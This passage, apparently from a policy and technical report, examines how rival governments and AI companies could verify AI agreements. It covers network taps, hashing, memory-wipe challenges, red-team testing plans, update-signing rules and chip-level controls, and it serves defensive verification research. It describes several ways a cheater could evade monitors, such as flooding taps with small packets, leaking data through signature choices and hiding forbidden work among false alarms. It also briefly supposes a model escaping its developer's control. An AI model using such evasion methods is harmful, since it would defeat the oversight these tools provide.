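A check can fail without anyone cheating. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a chip's memory, or the checking software can mishandle an unusual case. Cankaya uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of telling such faults from cheating.

If the government makes 10,000 checks a day and one in 10,000 fails even when the company is honest, it will see about one false alarm a day. If it treats each failure as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. If it gets used to ignoring failures, the company can cheat at about the same rate and blame the equipment. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

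Even one unexplained failure weakens the statistics. With one failure in n checks, the 95% limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Some failures are easier to interpret than others. If the company cannot produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the check outright. If the data matches but the recomputed answer is different, the company may have lied about its work or settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the machines in the room disagree with each other, either side may be at fault, and the room releases nothing until somebody investigates.

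Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system before they rely on it, so they know which faults are normal and how often they happen. They would also agree in advance on a series of steps for deciding whether a fault came from error or malice, with each step disclosing more than the last. For instance, they could repeat the check, then give more weight to the third party's machine, then take the suspect part to a laboratory, and finally let people examine the data. The draft does not set out such a procedure.

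Attribution is hardest when the check requires judgement. An agreement might forbid using AI for fraud or secret influence campaigns, and Cankaya suggests that AI "inspector agents" in the sealed room could read the sampled conversations for such uses. Two forum readers objected that these agents would raise many false alarms. A cheater could keep the alarms from its forbidden work within the normal rate of false alarms, and over time the government would learn to dismiss alarms. One of them added that investigating alarms better could not fully solve this, because the inspector agents' error rate limits what any investigation can establish.

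This is a good reason to begin with rules that a machine can check exactly. A model is either on the approved list or not, and a mismatch is much harder to explain away than an inspector agent's opinion of a conversation.

### A neutral data centre instead

Harack and colleagues also combine commitments with later checks, but they would run the checks in the jointly guarded neutral data centre described earlier. The commitments could come from confidential computing on the AI chips or from new hardware on the network. Using both would give the government two sources of evidence that do not depend on the same manufacturer.

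| | Cankaya's sealed room | Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the company's secrets go? | They stay in its own data centre | Selected data goes to a shared site |
| Whose machines do the checking? | Each side's own, and preferably a third party's | Shared machines that both sides have inspected |
| What do both sides have to trust? | Splitters, one-way links and the room's shielding | The centre's hardware, software and security |
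| How many sites need the strictest protection? | One in every monitored data centre | One or a few |
| What if the agreement collapses? | The company still has its secrets, and probably the government's machines too | The host country could seize the site and the data in it |

The main disagreement is about whether rivals can learn to trust the same chip. Cankaya advises researchers to give that goal very low priority. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about simple chips for network equipment. These do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could make them together in an older type of factory. Harack and colleagues think hardware outside the AI chip might take only several months of concentrated work to design, build and deploy, though they say the difficulty and cost of using it at scale are unknown.

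Cankaya's approach has the advantage if that kind of joint manufacturing fails. Its weakness is that it uses many rooms, and secrets could leak from each one. A government also could not easily take its machine home after it had handled a company's weights, for the same reason that a detector could not be removed after measuring a warhead.

The two designs can be combined. Cankaya leaves open whether to have a room in every data centre or a few shared rooms, and a neutral site could hold each side's own machines as easily as shared machines. The parties would then have fewer places to guard and would not need a chip that both trusted, but the company would have to let some of its data leave the building.

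### What the two sides still have to design together

Using separate equipment does not remove the need for joint work. The machines have to exchange data and reach identical results, so the two sides would need to agree on at least these things:

- **The hashes.** They have to fix how much traffic goes into each one. If the batches are very small, the government could guess a short message and test whether its hash matches. If they are very large, the company has to bring more of its customers' data into the room for every check.
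- **The signatures.** The company can recalculate a hash but not the tap's signature, because it does not have the tap's key. Some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same data, and a dishonest tap could use the choice between them to send a message. The two sides should pick a method that allows only one.
- **The recomputation.** Both sides need the same written description of the arithmetic, down to the order in which to add numbers. They should then write their programs separately, since a flaw in a shared program would affect both sides' machines and comparing the results would not reveal it.
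- **The rules for judging the work.** In Cankaya's design, the small trusted computers can check that both sides have signed a program before it runs. The company would therefore see the government's screening software before signing it, and any secret test questions would need separate protection.
- **The inspections.** Both sides have to be able to examine the splitters, one-way links and shielding. Cankaya wants these parts to be easy to swap, so that either side can send one to a laboratory at a moment's notice.

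Publishing these shared parts would reveal little, since the company will have the whole system in its building. It would also let other people attack the design before anyone depends on it. Harack and colleagues call for open projects to develop verification infrastructure that anyone could use.

Each side could still keep the inside of its own machines secret. For example, the government's tap could contain a classified chip, because the company protects itself by controlling what leaves the tap and doesn't need to know how it works. The company would want to shield the tap and search it for hidden radios.

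## Testing, updating and controlling a tool in use

The company and the government can agree on every detail of the tap's design and still be wrong about how it behaves when a skilled attacker tries to fool it. They should attack it themselves before they rely on it. Once it is in use, they need a way to repair it that doesn't give control of it to whoever writes the repair.

### Attacking a tool before anyone relies on it

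A red team, a group that plays the attacker, should test the tap by acting as a dishonest company trying to run forbidden work unnoticed and as a dishonest government trying to smuggle out customers' messages. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that participants in a workshop of about 40 people warned that it is easy to underestimate what great powers can do in cyberattacks, and that verification equipment must not give them new ways in.

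The red team should write the test plan and keep it secret. A vendor that wrote the plan could leave out attacks it knows would work, and a vendor that saw it in advance could fix only the weaknesses listed there. The red team should still get the tool's full design, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle.

The rules for publishing failures also have to be set before testing starts. If the vendor can veto publication, outsiders can't tell whether a test found no failures or the vendor suppressed them. A short delay before publication is reasonable, since attackers can use a published flaw until somebody fixes it. When the tool is used between rivals, the rules must also require the red team to tell both sides about a flaw at the same time, or the side that hears first could exploit it against the other.

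The parties should fix a tool's alarm threshold before testing it. A more sensitive alarm catches more cheating but also raises more false alarms. If a vendor could change the threshold between tests, it could report a high detection rate from one and a low false-alarm rate from the other, even if no single threshold achieved both.

They should also count alarms for the whole site. Kimpson's power monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip raised one every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

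Showing that false alarms are rare requires many checks of compliant work. If the government makes 10,000 checks a day and will tolerate one false alarm a month, the false alarm rate can be at most 1 in 300,000. By the 3/n rule, the parties would need about 900,000 checks of compliant work without a single alarm to be 95% confident of that. Those checks should include days with software updates and failing chips, when compliant machines behave oddly. The red team could also stage a few violations without warning the investigators, to find out whether they still take alarms seriously.

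### Amodo's pilot

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. As of early December 2026, it has published tests of separate parts but no results for the whole system.

Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* asks whether ordinary hardware can hash everything on a 400-gigabit link, which can carry up to 595 million packets a second. On a server processor with 32 cores, a fast method called SipHash kept up at every packet size, as long as the data was already in memory. The results were worse when packets arrived over a real cable:

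| Packet size | Which methods kept up with the incoming traffic |
|---|---|
| 64 to 512 bytes | None |
| 1,500 bytes | SipHash and AES-GMAC |
| 9,000 bytes | SipHash, AES-GMAC and BLAKE3 |

AI data centres often use the largest packets, so the result is encouraging for ordinary operation. But a dishonest company could flood the link with tiny packets until the tap missed some, and hide forbidden traffic among them. The tap would at least have to count the packets it missed. This approach also needs a bulky server for every link. Amodo tried a more compact network processor from Nvidia, but it reached only about 162 gigabits a second.

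The hashes have to be long enough that two packets don't share one by accident. If there are N possible hashes, the first such match comes after about √(πN/2) packets. For a 64-bit hash that is 5.4 billion packets, which the link could carry in nine seconds, whereas reaching the first match with a 128-bit hash would take about 1,200 years.

Deliberate matches are a bigger problem. Amodo gives an example in which CRC32, a checksum meant to catch accidental errors, produces the same value for two payment messages, one for 1,000 and one for 9,000. To prevent such forgeries, the tap could use a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. Amodo sees the keyed hash as a possible advantage when the verifier controls the device.

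In Cankaya's design, however, the company has to recalculate the hashes to make sure that the tap sends nothing else. SipHash and AES-GMAC, the two fastest methods, fit this design badly because the company would need the key to recalculate their hashes, and neither method was designed to resist forgery by someone who knows the key. BLAKE3 works without a key, but it kept up only with the largest packets.

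Amodo's *Memory Wipes* tests the memory challenge from Cankaya's design. Filling a machine's memory with random data sent over the network would be slow, so the government sends only a short starting value. The machine then fills its memory with hashes, each calculated from earlier ones.

A cheater could delete some of the hashes to make room for a model and recalculate them on demand. Amodo assumes that answers must arrive within a millisecond, and its test processor can calculate about 41,000 hashes in that time. Amodo arranges the data so that replacing a deleted hash takes at least 65,536 hash calculations.

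Amodo estimates from its measurements that wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray, a newer Nvidia server unit, would take 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. Amodo later posted a correction to its first published figures, which had left out part of the security requirement.

Amodo expects to leave less than one gigabyte unwiped for the operating system and drivers. If that figure is per machine, 1,000 machines could together retain almost a terabyte of data, enough to store a large model. The government would then also have to stop the machines from combining the retained data.

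### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial in which Lucid is fitting its equipment to two servers, with eight H100s each, that a government-funded research institute uses for everyday work. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, whether their activity matches a declared list of jobs, and which model they have loaded.

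Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute is in charge of attacking it. The institute writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid. The two agree on a publication procedure before testing begins, and it covers failures as well as successes. The planned attacks include:

- replacing the memory chip that holds a server's firmware
- faking attestations and power readings
- sending data through hidden network channels
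- flooding the equipment with traffic
- physically tampering with it

Lucid's targets are to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10%, detect any unauthorised move of the chips or excessive network traffic, and fix every flaw rated high or critical. The last target depends on the skill of the red team, because a weak team would find few flaws to fix. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 10% error could hide work equal to that of 10,000 chips unless other evidence exposed it.

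The project is due to run for 18 months, and neither Lucid nor the institute has yet published red-team results. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved scaling to 100,000 chips, and that the system is not good enough for a treaty. Tests by one government's institute would also not satisfy a rival government, which would want its own engineers to do the testing.

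Amodo and Lucid both stand to gain from demand for these tools. Milton, who runs Amodo, admits to "talking our own book" in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) and suggests that suppliers could become very valuable if every AI data centre needs their products. Lucid has developed what it calls Sovereignty Certificates. Its research interests include proofs of a chip's location and the enforcement of export controls, according to *Lucid Computing*, a page from the research training programme MATS. Regulators who required such proofs would create a market for Lucid.

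The firms are not independent checks on each other either, because Amodo promotes Lucid's testbed alongside its own pilot and Lucid measures the field's progress with Amodo's scorecard. The scorecard rates the security of recomputation servers as behind schedule and red-teaming of recomputation as not started. According to Milton, only about 15 full-time engineers in the world work on AI verification, so qualified reviewers with no ties to the builders are scarce. Milton proposes that the UK AI Security Institute review Amodo's pilot, perhaps by trying to disguise training as inference.

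### What AI flaw-finding changes

AI models can now do much of a red team's search for flaws. In early 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the company reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Some of those systems are open, like Linux, and others are mostly closed, like Windows. The total does not separate flaws found by reading source code from flaws found without access to it, so it cannot show whether open or closed systems are safer.

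Other evidence from 2026 suggests that closed designs give limited protection. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes attacks by outside researchers on Nvidia graphics cards. The researchers could flip bits they had no permission to change by accessing memory in particular patterns. One attack, GeForge, flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060 and used this to take control of the whole computer. The researchers did not need Nvidia to publish its designs. Dittmar and colleagues likewise found the unchecked signature in Apple's service by probing the servers.

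Open code also lets defenders do work that is hard without access to the code. Anthropic's proofs about 123 open-source libraries are an example, since anyone with the code can repeat that kind of work.

The argument for secrecy is that it gives defenders time. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public so that attackers could not use it immediately, which makes sense only if a delay helps defenders. Keeping a tool closed creates a similar delay, because an attacker has to extract the program from the device before a model can search it for flaws. The delay matters more now that flaws are quick to find but still slow to fix. Engineers on both sides have to review a fix for the tap, rebuild it, compare hashes and install it. Once they publish the fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw, then exploit it on any tap still running the old version.

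The delay is less useful than usual for a verification tool. The company has the tap in its building, so it can extract the program and have a model search it for flaws. Closed code would also keep out independent researchers who might have reported those flaws. On balance, this favours publishing the code, provided that somebody pays for repairs. An open tool without maintainers, like FlashProve, would be worst off, because attackers could search it easily and nobody would have a duty to fix it.

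Publication also gives more help to the side with the better model. If an American company keeps its best flaw-finding model private, American officials may learn of weaknesses in the tap that Chinese reviewers cannot find. Keeping the code closed would not remove this advantage. The two sides could reduce it by delaying publication until each has searched the code with its own best models, and by keeping the tap's program small enough for people to check.

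### Replacing broken cryptography

A flaw in the mathematics is harder to deal with than a flaw in the code. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected.

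OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the affected algorithms, but the recommended replacements suggest that the weaknesses are in public-key methods, which computers use to sign data and agree on secret keys. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish how they found the weaknesses. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the companies had planned to replace their own systems' cryptography over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

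The tap relies on two kinds of cryptography that fail in different ways. If the signature method breaks, an attacker can sign false records or a malicious update. Earlier records are safe if both sides kept copies, because a forgery would not match the copies.

If the hash function breaks, old records become doubtful too. Under the design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an auditor can challenge a hash long after the tap recorded it, so a company that had learned how to make two pieces of data with the same hash could send one and later show the other. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI made two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, a widely used hash function, 12 years after cryptographers had shown that it should be possible.

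The parties could rehash the stored traffic with a new method while the old one still works, but a full 400-gigabit-per-second link carries about 4.3 million gigabytes a day. Using two unrelated hash functions from the start would avoid the need to rehash, though it would add to the load on hardware that can already barely keep up.

A replacement signature method also has to be ready in advance. If the tap accepts any update with a valid signature, attackers who can forge that signature can install their own update. The tap should leave the factory with keys for a second, unrelated method and require both signatures on every update. An attacker would then have to break both methods.

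Both parties have to agree on the second method, which may be hard. After Dual_EC_DRBG, a rival government has reason to hesitate over a standard the NSA recommends. China has national standards for signatures and hashes, and in 2025 it began work on post-quantum ones. Each side could choose one method, and the tap could use both.

A new signing method can also break the rule that each piece of data should have only one valid signature. NIST's main post-quantum signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, both allow many valid signatures for the same data. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes long, which is enough in principle to hide a page of text. The tap could sign once a day instead of once per batch, which would reduce the amount of data that could leak this way but not eliminate it.

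The December statement also shows that some governments learn of weaknesses before others do. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. A treaty is unlikely to make governments share every weakness their researchers find, so each side should assume that the other may already know how to break one of the tap's methods.

### When any two of three parties must sign an update

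If the vendor alone signs updates, it can change what the tap does, as Nvidia can with its location service. If the company and the government must both sign, neither can change it alone, but either can block a repair. A company exploiting a flaw, for example, would have a strong incentive to keep objecting to the fix.

A third key can break the deadlock. In this example, the company, the government and a neutral institute each hold one, and the tap accepts any update with two valid signatures. The company can still unplug the tap or refuse to install an update, because the tap is in its building.

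| | What it can do alone | What it cannot do alone | What it can do with the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Refuse to install an update | Change the software, or stop the others from approving an update | Approve a version that ignores some of its traffic |
| Government | Refuse to accept the tap's results | Change the software, or keep an old version in use | Approve a version that tries to send out customers' messages |
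| Institute | Publish its objections | Approve or block anything | Decide any dispute between the other two |

The arrangement handles absence and theft well. If each party has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign in an emergency, a rule requiring all three signatures would fail in 27% of emergencies, compared with about 3% for the two-of-three rule. If each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of a thief getting the two keys needed that year is about 1 in 850. These figures assume that the parties act independently, which would not be true if two of them were close allies.

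The institute is the weak point, because either side can gain control of the tap's software by bribing or threatening it. The company does not depend entirely on the vote, because its splitter and relay, which are outside the tap, would still expose a version that sent out anything other than hashes. The government has less protection against a version that ignores traffic, but it could insist on rebuilding every release and testing it on a spare tap before accepting its results.

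Refusing to install an update should have a known consequence. The government could treat the tap's records after a refusal as missing, which counts as a failed check under Cankaya's rules. The company would still control its building but could not use that control to avoid inspection unnoticed.

### Emergency fixes between rivals

An emergency is a good opportunity to insert a backdoor, since everyone is in a hurry. The parties could agree on a procedure while nothing is wrong:

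1. Whoever finds the flaw reports it to all three key holders at once.
2. Any one of them can order the affected function off, but not add or change anything. The parties use guards, power meters or other evidence until it is back.
3. The engineers write the smallest fix that works. Each side rebuilds it and compares the hashes before signing.
4. The fix expires after a few weeks unless all three have reviewed it properly by then.
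5. Every tap installs it within a short, agreed period and afterwards refuses to return to the old version.

Step 2 lets the company switch off part of the tap by making a false report, so each order to switch off part of it should trigger an inspection. Step 5 prevents a problem that Aarne and Petrie raise for AI chips. If one state waits until all the others have updated, it is briefly the only one that can still break the new rules.

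Testing also has to continue after release. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting security researchers obtain randomly chosen devices and try new attacks on them. For the tap, this would show whether devices from the latest batch are as secure as the ones the red team originally attacked.

### Building shared control into AI chips

More is at stake if the tool can stop an AI chip as well as observe it. Aarne and Petrie study flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), a proposal to seal a secure processor in with each AI chip. The processor could report on what the chip does, or enforce agreed rules by blocking forbidden work. An operator who wanted to break the rules would have to defeat the seal or find a flaw in the processor.

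In the basic design, a few major states or groups of states act as approvers, and their public keys go into each processor at assembly. All the approvers must sign any change to the rules. Each version expires, for example after three months, and a processor without a valid version locks down, so every operator has to install security fixes and new rules.

A state that had secretly learned to bypass the processor could exploit expiry by refusing to approve the next version. Its rivals' chips would then lock when the current version expired, while its own kept running. To prevent this, extending the current version could require fewer approvers than adopting a new one.

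That number is difficult to choose. With three approvers, such as the United States, China and a bloc of other countries, there are two obvious options:

- **One signature is enough.** Nobody can shut down the others' chips. But a state could publicly approve stricter rules, secretly extend the old version and keep using it in a hidden data centre.
- **Two signatures are necessary.** A single state can't extend the old version in secret. But two approvers can threaten to withhold the extension unless the third gives in to their demands.

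Chips could attest to the version they are running, though a state might claim that some of its chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and will not approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

If two of the three approvers could also change the rules, they could write a rule to slow down a type of chip used mainly by the third, or threaten to do so to make a leading AI developer share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto. The drawback is that new safety rules would pass only when the approver least worried about the risk agreed. Some people might want two approvers to be able to overrule the third, as a check on a state that was gaining too much power.

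Alternatively, a chip might need a fresh licence every month, signed by any one of the three approvers. Disabling a country's chips would then require all three to refuse, but a single friendly approver could keep a violator's chips running.

Governments could also use the system against their own citizens, for example by blocking models they dislike. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only in specialised AI chips, not in personal devices. They would also like an expired processor to fall back to a basic set of permissions, such as running any computation on a small enough cluster, so that no government could disable a chip completely. They expect this to be very hard to build into early versions.

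A processor that only reports gives governments much less new power, because the operator can see each request and refuse it. It may also make an agreement more stable. Aarne and Petrie model two rivals who each value keeping the agreement at 1 and winning an AI race at W. Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe, which happens with probability d if they race. If the first to cheat wins the race with probability p, provided there is no catastrophe, cheating pays when

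W × (1 − d) × p > 1

With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, the cheater would need more than a 74% chance of winning. With W = 2, about 56% would be enough, so the result depends heavily on how much each side wants to win.

Enforcement can raise p. If one side finds a flaw that frees all its chips at once, the other side's chips stay locked until its engineers find a way to bypass the locks. With reporting alone, the other side can respond as soon as it detects the cheating, but both sides would then have unrestricted chips and the race could become dangerous very quickly.

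## Setting up joint development between states and organisations today

A tap shared by two rivals needs an organisation to write its specification, test it and manage its keys. No such organisation exists yet. However, a joint project could build on the testing software that government institutes in friendly countries already share, and on the official AI talks that the United States and China resumed in 2026.

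### Software that government testers already share

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. A test in Inspect has a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a method of scoring the answers. The software logs every exchange, so an evaluator in another country can repeat the test or see why an answer failed.

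Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has a similar tool called Moonshot. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used both tools in a pilot test, but that neither was itself a product of international cooperation. In both cases, one country built the tool and its partners adopted it. This is easier between friendly countries, and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) notes that the network's first members did not include China.

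Inspect records a model's answers but cannot show which weights produced them. A company could connect Inspect to a safer model than the one its customers use. To rule that out, a tester would also need a cryptographic commitment to the weights and a way to check that those weights produced the answers, such as recomputation or an enclave like the one in OpenMined's pilot.

### What the White House accord's auditors would need

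Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will soon need outside auditors, because on September 29, 2026, they signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), but federal legislation could follow (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

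The companies have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company must form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will write its own standards and can hire its auditor a month before it has to settle them.

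Desai (2026) objects in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

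Common tools could supply part of what is missing:

- **The same test software.** If two auditors use the same version and settings, a score from one company means the same as a score from another.
- **A commitment to the tested model's weights.** The auditor could later check that customers were getting that model.
- **A log the company cannot edit.** It should include runs that crashed or that somebody stopped early.
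- **A place for private questions.** Otherwise the company could train its next model on this year's audit.
- **A standard statement of scope.** Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

If the company supplies the test software, the auditor may not notice what the software leaves out. Suppose the auditor asks 1,000 questions about weapons and the model gives dangerous answers to 20 of them. All 20 answers are very long, and the software discards very long answers as errors. The auditor sees no dangerous answers and, by the 3/n rule, concludes with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%, when the true rate is 2%. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, and the auditor would discover it only by reading the code or repeating the test with other software.

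The company could also change the software between audits, and the auditor couldn't then tell whether the model had improved or the test had become easier. It would be safer if the company provided only a documented connection to its model and the auditor brought everything else.

Shared software does not make an auditor independent, because a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else next year. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and submit to outside quality reviews. Public tools would help with the reviews, because a second auditor could rerun the first auditor's test.

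### Who else is asking for verification

The strongest demand for tools that work between countries has come from employees of AI companies. More than 1,100 of them signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that research on controlling AI is limited more by time than by chips, energy or money, and that the United States and China could work together to give it more time.

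In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

These rules would need different tools. Outside testers could use software like Inspect. The power to block training is of little use without a way to detect that training is happening. The waiting period is the hardest to check, because a model that writes code for AI research uses electricity in much the same way as one that writes code for a bank. An inspector would need a complete record of how the company had used the model internally, and would have to decide which requests counted as research.

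A government can punish a company in its own country for lying to an auditor, but it has no such power over a foreign rival. Tools that are good enough for the White House accord may therefore be too weak for a treaty. Work on them could still fund engineers and reveal faults early.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

US President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to start a new government dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, the two leaders agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

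US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the United States and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control (official account in Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

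Neither government has announced joint work on verification tools or explained how the incident channel will work. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two sides also need to agree on what an incident is, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest as a subject for cooperation. Verification would come up naturally here, because if one government reported that it had shut down a model that escaped its developer's control, the other would want evidence.

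Both governments would also have trouble staffing a joint project. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (July 2026) finds that in each country, the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people with authority. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and has no power to regulate. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

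China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Engineers from the two bodies could probably write a specification together, but they would need permission from other officials to enter a data centre.

### The Safe AI Forum paper

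Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published the paper by Shih and colleagues, whose 12 authors include Chinese and Western researchers. Drawing on past cooperation, they argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate more on risks that cross borders. They then examine how to turn goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. Xi's goal of keeping AI under human control is too broad to check as it stands, but an inspector could test a claim that a particular group of servers has no connection to the internet.

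The paper discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In the data centre example, inspectors and auditors would provide oversight, cryptographic proofs like FlashProve's would show which model gave an answer, and network taps and power meters would be part of the infrastructure.

Shih and colleagues also expect that finding practical ways to make research on these tools mutually trusted will take more research and testing, and that researchers will have to involve public authorities and people who work in the industry. Involving them early makes the tools more likely to be accepted. A government that helped write the requirements already knows why most of the parts are there, so it doesn't have to search somebody else's finished design for deliberate flaws.

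### Whether verification research is safe to share

Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas in which rivals might work together on AI safety: verification, shared protocols, shared infrastructure and model evaluations. They judged the first two to be the easier ones, after considering four risks:

| Risk of cooperating | Why verification research carries less of it | Where it remains |
|---|---|---|
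| The work makes AI more capable everywhere | Measuring how much computing a training run used does not improve the model | Mathematical analysis of a model could reveal abilities its developer did not know about |
| The rival gains more than its partner | The parties can restrict the work to claims whose content both already know | One side may be better placed to use an unexpected discovery |
| The rival learns secrets | Some equipment works without knowledge of the AI chip's design | Visitors to a data centre may learn about its hardware and security |
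| The rival plants a backdoor | Open development with large rewards for reporting flaws makes discovery more likely | Some mechanisms are much easier to subvert than others |

They draw on the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft carried certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect them before takeoff. The treaty limited in advance what each side could learn, as the output rules for an enclave do. As relations declined, the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

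The Safe AI Forum paper is not independent support for this judgement, because Siddiqui and Mindermann worked on both papers. The judgement is harder to defend where export controls apply or security work is secret.

Bucknall and colleagues note that academics who work with researchers from a rival country may have to check their partners against sanctions lists and consult the US Commerce Control List, which includes encryption software. A network tap uses a lot of cryptography, so the team should publish its specification and code from the start to benefit from the exemption for public technology.

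The rules can also change suddenly. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to it, and Anthropic withdrew the model from public use. A similar order could stop a joint project in the middle of a test. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting did not settle the dispute over AI chips, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on chips among the threats to better relations.

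Secrecy is a problem even when both governments want the project to succeed. Suppose an American engineer on the joint team knows a secret way to read keys out of a chip that the team plans to use. If the engineer objects to the chip, the Chinese engineers will suspect a weakness and look for it. If the engineer keeps quiet, the tap will have a flaw that the United States can exploit. The team could let either side reject a part without giving a reason, but a rejection could still suggest to the other side that the part has a weakness.

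Rivals have shared security technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

Rivals can probably develop hashing formats and checks on public models together with little risk. Joint work on tamper protection and chip inspection is much more doubtful, because an engineer who can judge whether a casing is secure usually also knows how to break into one.

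### Technical exchange, joint research or a third country

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want the US-China dialogue to stay modest, with experts from both governments meeting regularly to share their methods for testing models and reducing risks. The two sides would not trade concessions or aim for a treaty or even shared norms. They might eventually discuss limits on releasing models, once they had built some trust. Carnegie Endowment (2026) supports a similar approach, which it calls "AI safety in parallel", and considers binding agreements with real force probably impossible for now.

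If neither side's restraint depends on the other's, neither urgently needs to verify that the other is restraining itself. This is a reasonable argument against negotiating inspections in 2026, but a weaker argument against developing verification tools. The nuclear projects show that joint equipment can take longer to develop than political interest lasts, so engineers who wait for a treaty before starting may finish too late.

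MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep export controls out of the dialogue, which is difficult because its first session was part of trade talks. They say an earlier meeting, in Geneva in 2024, failed because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political officials. The Asia Society describes the American side as generalists too. On either account, the meeting lacked people on both sides who understood the technology and could make decisions.

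Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks cooperation should come before trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) proposes that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere first work out together which abilities to test, what evidence to require and how to check models without exposing their weights. Dong wants verification to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", partly because developers update their models often.

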